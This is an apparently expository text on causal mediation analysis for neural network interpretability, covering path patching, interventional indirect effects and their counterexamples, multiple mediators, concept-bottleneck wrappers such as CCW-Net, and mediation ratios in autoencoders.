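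Wang and colleagues used the following procedure to trace the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, holding all other heads at their clean values. Save what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwriting only the receiver with the saved value, and record the fall in the logit difference.

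This blocks every path from sender to receiver that passes through another attention head. The model still recomputes the MLPs in the third pass, so part of what looks like a direct connection between two heads may pass through the MLPs between them. In the fourth pass, the model also recomputes the components after the receiver, so self-repair can still hide part of the effect. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they avoid this problem by using the final state of the residual stream as the receiver.

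The effect of a whole node can differ greatly from the effect along one of its edges. In their 70-billion-parameter model, Lieberum and colleagues found 45 heads and MLPs that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct answer's letter in multiple-choice questions. When they patched each of these as a node, its total effect matched its direct effect only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a far larger total effect than direct effect, because it moved information that the heads selecting the letter depended on. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They had no satisfying explanation for this, though they suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong.

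*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents path patching as a general way to state and test claims about where in a network a behaviour is located, and describes it as efficient enough for real models. The efficiency claim is reasonable for testing a particular hypothesis, but an unguided search takes much more compute, since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 32,491 edges by the count used earlier.

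### Drawing the mediator at random

Another approach keeps ordinary experiments and changes the question. The natural indirect effect requires each person's own M(a'). The interventional indirect effect uses G(a') instead, a random draw from the values that M(a') takes among people with the same observed characteristics C:

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))]

A lottery chooses G(a'), so it cannot be related to how a person would respond. The independence that researchers previously had to assume across two worlds now holds by construction. The effect also remains identified when the treatment changes a confounder L, as AZT changes pneumonia, if L and C include everything that confounds mediator and outcome. The formula is

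Σ_c Σ_m [Σ_l E[Y | a, m, l, c] × P(l | a, c)] × [P(m | a, c) − P(m | a', c)] × P(c)

The inner sum averages over the values of L that go with a, whatever value of m the lottery assigns.

In the earlier AZT example, two populations gave identical results in every trial but had indirect effects of two thirds and one third. In both populations, two thirds of patients on AZT get pneumonia and two thirds receive antibiotics. Without AZT, one third receive antibiotics. Suppose everyone takes AZT and a lottery allocates the antibiotics. If two thirds of patients receive them, as on AZT, then 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 have untreated pneumonia and die. If one third receive them, as without AZT, 4/9 die. The interventional effect on survival is therefore 2/9 in both populations, and a trial can measure it.

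Interventional effects answer a different question, though. When doctors prescribe the antibiotics, every patient on AZT survives. When a lottery gives out the same quantity, 2/9 die, because some antibiotics go to people without pneumonia. Interventional effects add up to the difference in outcomes between two such lotteries, which need not equal the treatment's actual total effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) counts this as a limitation, but for some policy questions the lottery comparison is more useful. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* estimates how far women's risk of diabetes in pregnancy would fall if those with more childhood adversity had the same distribution of body mass index as those with little. A policy might shift that distribution, but it could not give each woman the exact weight she would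 have had after a different childhood.

More seriously, Miles objects that the interventional effect can be non-zero even when the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Such a case is easy to build with prompts.

- On half of all prompt pairs, a head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, but later layers ignore it and the outcome is always 0.
- On the other half, the head outputs 0 on both prompts, and the outcome equals whatever the head outputs.

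Patching the head's value from the partner prompt does not change the outcome on any pair. But a value drawn at random from all the clean prompts has a 50% chance of being 1, while one drawn from the corrupted prompts is always 0. On the pairs where later layers use the head, the outcome averages 0.5 with clean draws and 0 with corrupted draws. The interventional effect over all the pairs is 0.25.

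A researcher who recognised the two kinds of pair could draw within each kind and get the right answer, 0. In Miles's own counterexample, the groups can be distinguished only by a variable that the treatment changes, so C cannot include that variable. With a yes-or-no outcome, the effect in that counterexample can be arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated this kind of case in 2017 and argued that it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", since it needs two groups with no overlap. Miles answers that ruling it out requires a further assumption, and that one version of this assumption still allows the effect to have the wrong sign when every individual effect is in the same direction. I find VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen's argument fairly persuasive for people, since a complete lack of overlap must be rare.

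The split is more plausible in a network, because a head's output may vary on one prompt template while later layers use it only on another. Researchers who patch in values from randomly chosen prompts, rather than matched ones, can run into this problem.

*Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random draw with a matching rule. For a numerical mediator, someone at the 80th percentile under one treatment gets the value at the 80th percentile under the other. With several mediators, the method applies the rule in causal order, which requires knowing the causal graph. The rule also constructs these values without cross-world assumptions, but interpreting the results causally still requires that nothing unobserved confounds mediator and outcome. In a neural network, patching from the partner prompt supplies the actual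 value, so researchers don't have to estimate it from a percentile.

### Several mediators at once

Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, extend the random draws to several mediators without requiring researchers to know which mediator affects which. For two mediators, switched one after the other, the effects are

IE₁ = E[Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a'))] − E[Y(a, G₁(a'), G₂(a'))]

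IE₂ = E[Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a))] − E[Y(a, G₁(a), G₂(a'))]

total effect = direct effect + IE₁ + IE₂ + remainder

Each G is drawn separately, which breaks any link between the mediators. The remainder is the part of the effect that depends on that link, and it is generally zero if the mediators are independent given C and the treatment. *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects* (Lin and VanderWeele, 2017) applies random draws to effects along particular paths, the effects that path patching measures in a network.

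Components that read the same residual stream are unlikely to be independent, and when they are dependent, the remainder can account for the entire total effect. Suppose two heads both output 1 on half the clean prompts, both output −1 on the other half, and both output 0 on every corrupted prompt. The outcome is the product of their outputs, which is 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on corrupted ones. If the two heads' outputs are drawn separately, they agree only half the time, so the product averages 0. IE₁, IE₂ and the direct effect are all 0, and the remainder equals the total effect of 1.

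### Building a network without a bypass

Researchers can also build a network in which every path from input to output passes through the mediators. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* with a wrapper called CCW-Net. They freeze a trained network and pass its last internal layer to a new encoder, which produces one vector for each concept in a list, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft. Each vector's length shows whether its concept is present, and its direction can carry detail about how the concept appears. A small attention layer then computes the output from the concept vectors alone.

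Once all the concept vectors are fixed, the input cannot affect the output, so the direct effect is zero. Any randomness in the output layer is independent of everything upstream. This makes the assumption of no mediator–outcome confounding true by construction, but only for the concept vectors taken together. A single concept still shares upstream causes with the other concepts, which also affect the output. Someone who recorded only the concept "climb" and the output could therefore be misled, just as in an ordinary network.

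Rountree and colleagues added training penalties meant to ensure that replacing an absent concept's vector does not change the output, that the present concepts are enough to produce it, and that the concepts' separate contributions add up. To test the result on the two control tasks, they swapped concept vectors between similar inputs with different labels, averaged over the order of the swaps, and calculated how much of the change passed through concepts labelled as present. For bird species, they set each concept to absent in turn.

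| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the penalties | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control (2 of 4 concepts present) | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car racing (1 of 3 present) | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird species (112 concepts) | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, and on car racing the penalties' contribution is within the margin of error. The earlier models show that removing the bypass does not ensure that a vector has the effect its label suggests. Their outputs also depend only on their concept representations, and they predict the concepts nearly as accurately, but on the two control tasks the present concepts account for no more of the effect than they would if it were spread evenly.

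CCW-Net needs training data with accurate concept labels. In a separate set of runs on aircraft control, making 10% of the labels wrong cut the share carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the accuracy of concept prediction hardly changed. Labelling only 10% of the data did much less harm. CCW-Net can also perform worse. On car racing, its mean squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept model, although both could complete the track. Removing the penalties did not change the error, so they did not cause it. The findings also describe the wrapper, which may not compute its outputs in the same way as the network it imitates.

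The concepts also interact inside the bottleneck. The attention layer divides a fixed total of attention among them, and a concept set to zero still receives a share. Changing one concept therefore rescales the contributions of all the others.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, earlier trained networks to have a chosen causal structure without requiring a bottleneck. They write down a simple causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and train the network so that patching those parts gives the same result as patching the variables. In their smallest example, a network computes whether two inputs are both true, with one hidden unit meant to represent each input. It is right for all four input combinations, but 6 of the 32 possible patches give the wrong answer because each unit also responds slightly to the other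 input. A single training step on one of these patches corrects all six. The method requires researchers to know in advance what structure they want, whereas CCW-Net requires only a list of concepts.

### When every layer scores close to 1

The feature that makes a bottleneck attractive also limits what a mediation score can show. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, studied networks that compress a table row or an image into a short code and then reconstruct it. The encoders were purely sequential, with each layer reading only the one before. Roy and colleagues changed a group of input features and measured how far the code moved. They then repeated the change with one layer frozen at its original values, and calculated

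mediation ratio = (total effect − effect remaining) / total effect

The ratio was close to 1 for every layer and every group of features across 75 training runs with five kinds of autoencoder and five datasets, so it could not be used to tell the layers apart.

In this architecture, freezing any layer also fixes everything after it, so the remaining effect is zero and the ratio is 1, whether the weights are trained or random and however nonlinear the layers are. Roy and colleagues also found no ratios outside the range from 0 to 1. This is therefore not evidence of linearity, although they took it as a sign that the encoders behaved almost linearly.

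A bypass makes the ratio informative again. If a layer adds 2x to a stream that carries x, changing x by 1 changes the sum by 3. Freezing the layer leaves a change of 1, so the layer's ratio is 2/3. A layer that added only 0.5x would have a ratio of 1/3. If later layers are nonlinear, however, the bypass also allows the interactions that make the ratio depend on the rest of the run.

CCW-Net's concept layer is a full bottleneck, so the no-confounding assumption holds for the layer as a whole. The bottleneck also makes the layer's score uninformative, because the ratio would again be 1, even before training. Rountree and colleagues therefore divide the effect among the concepts within the layer.
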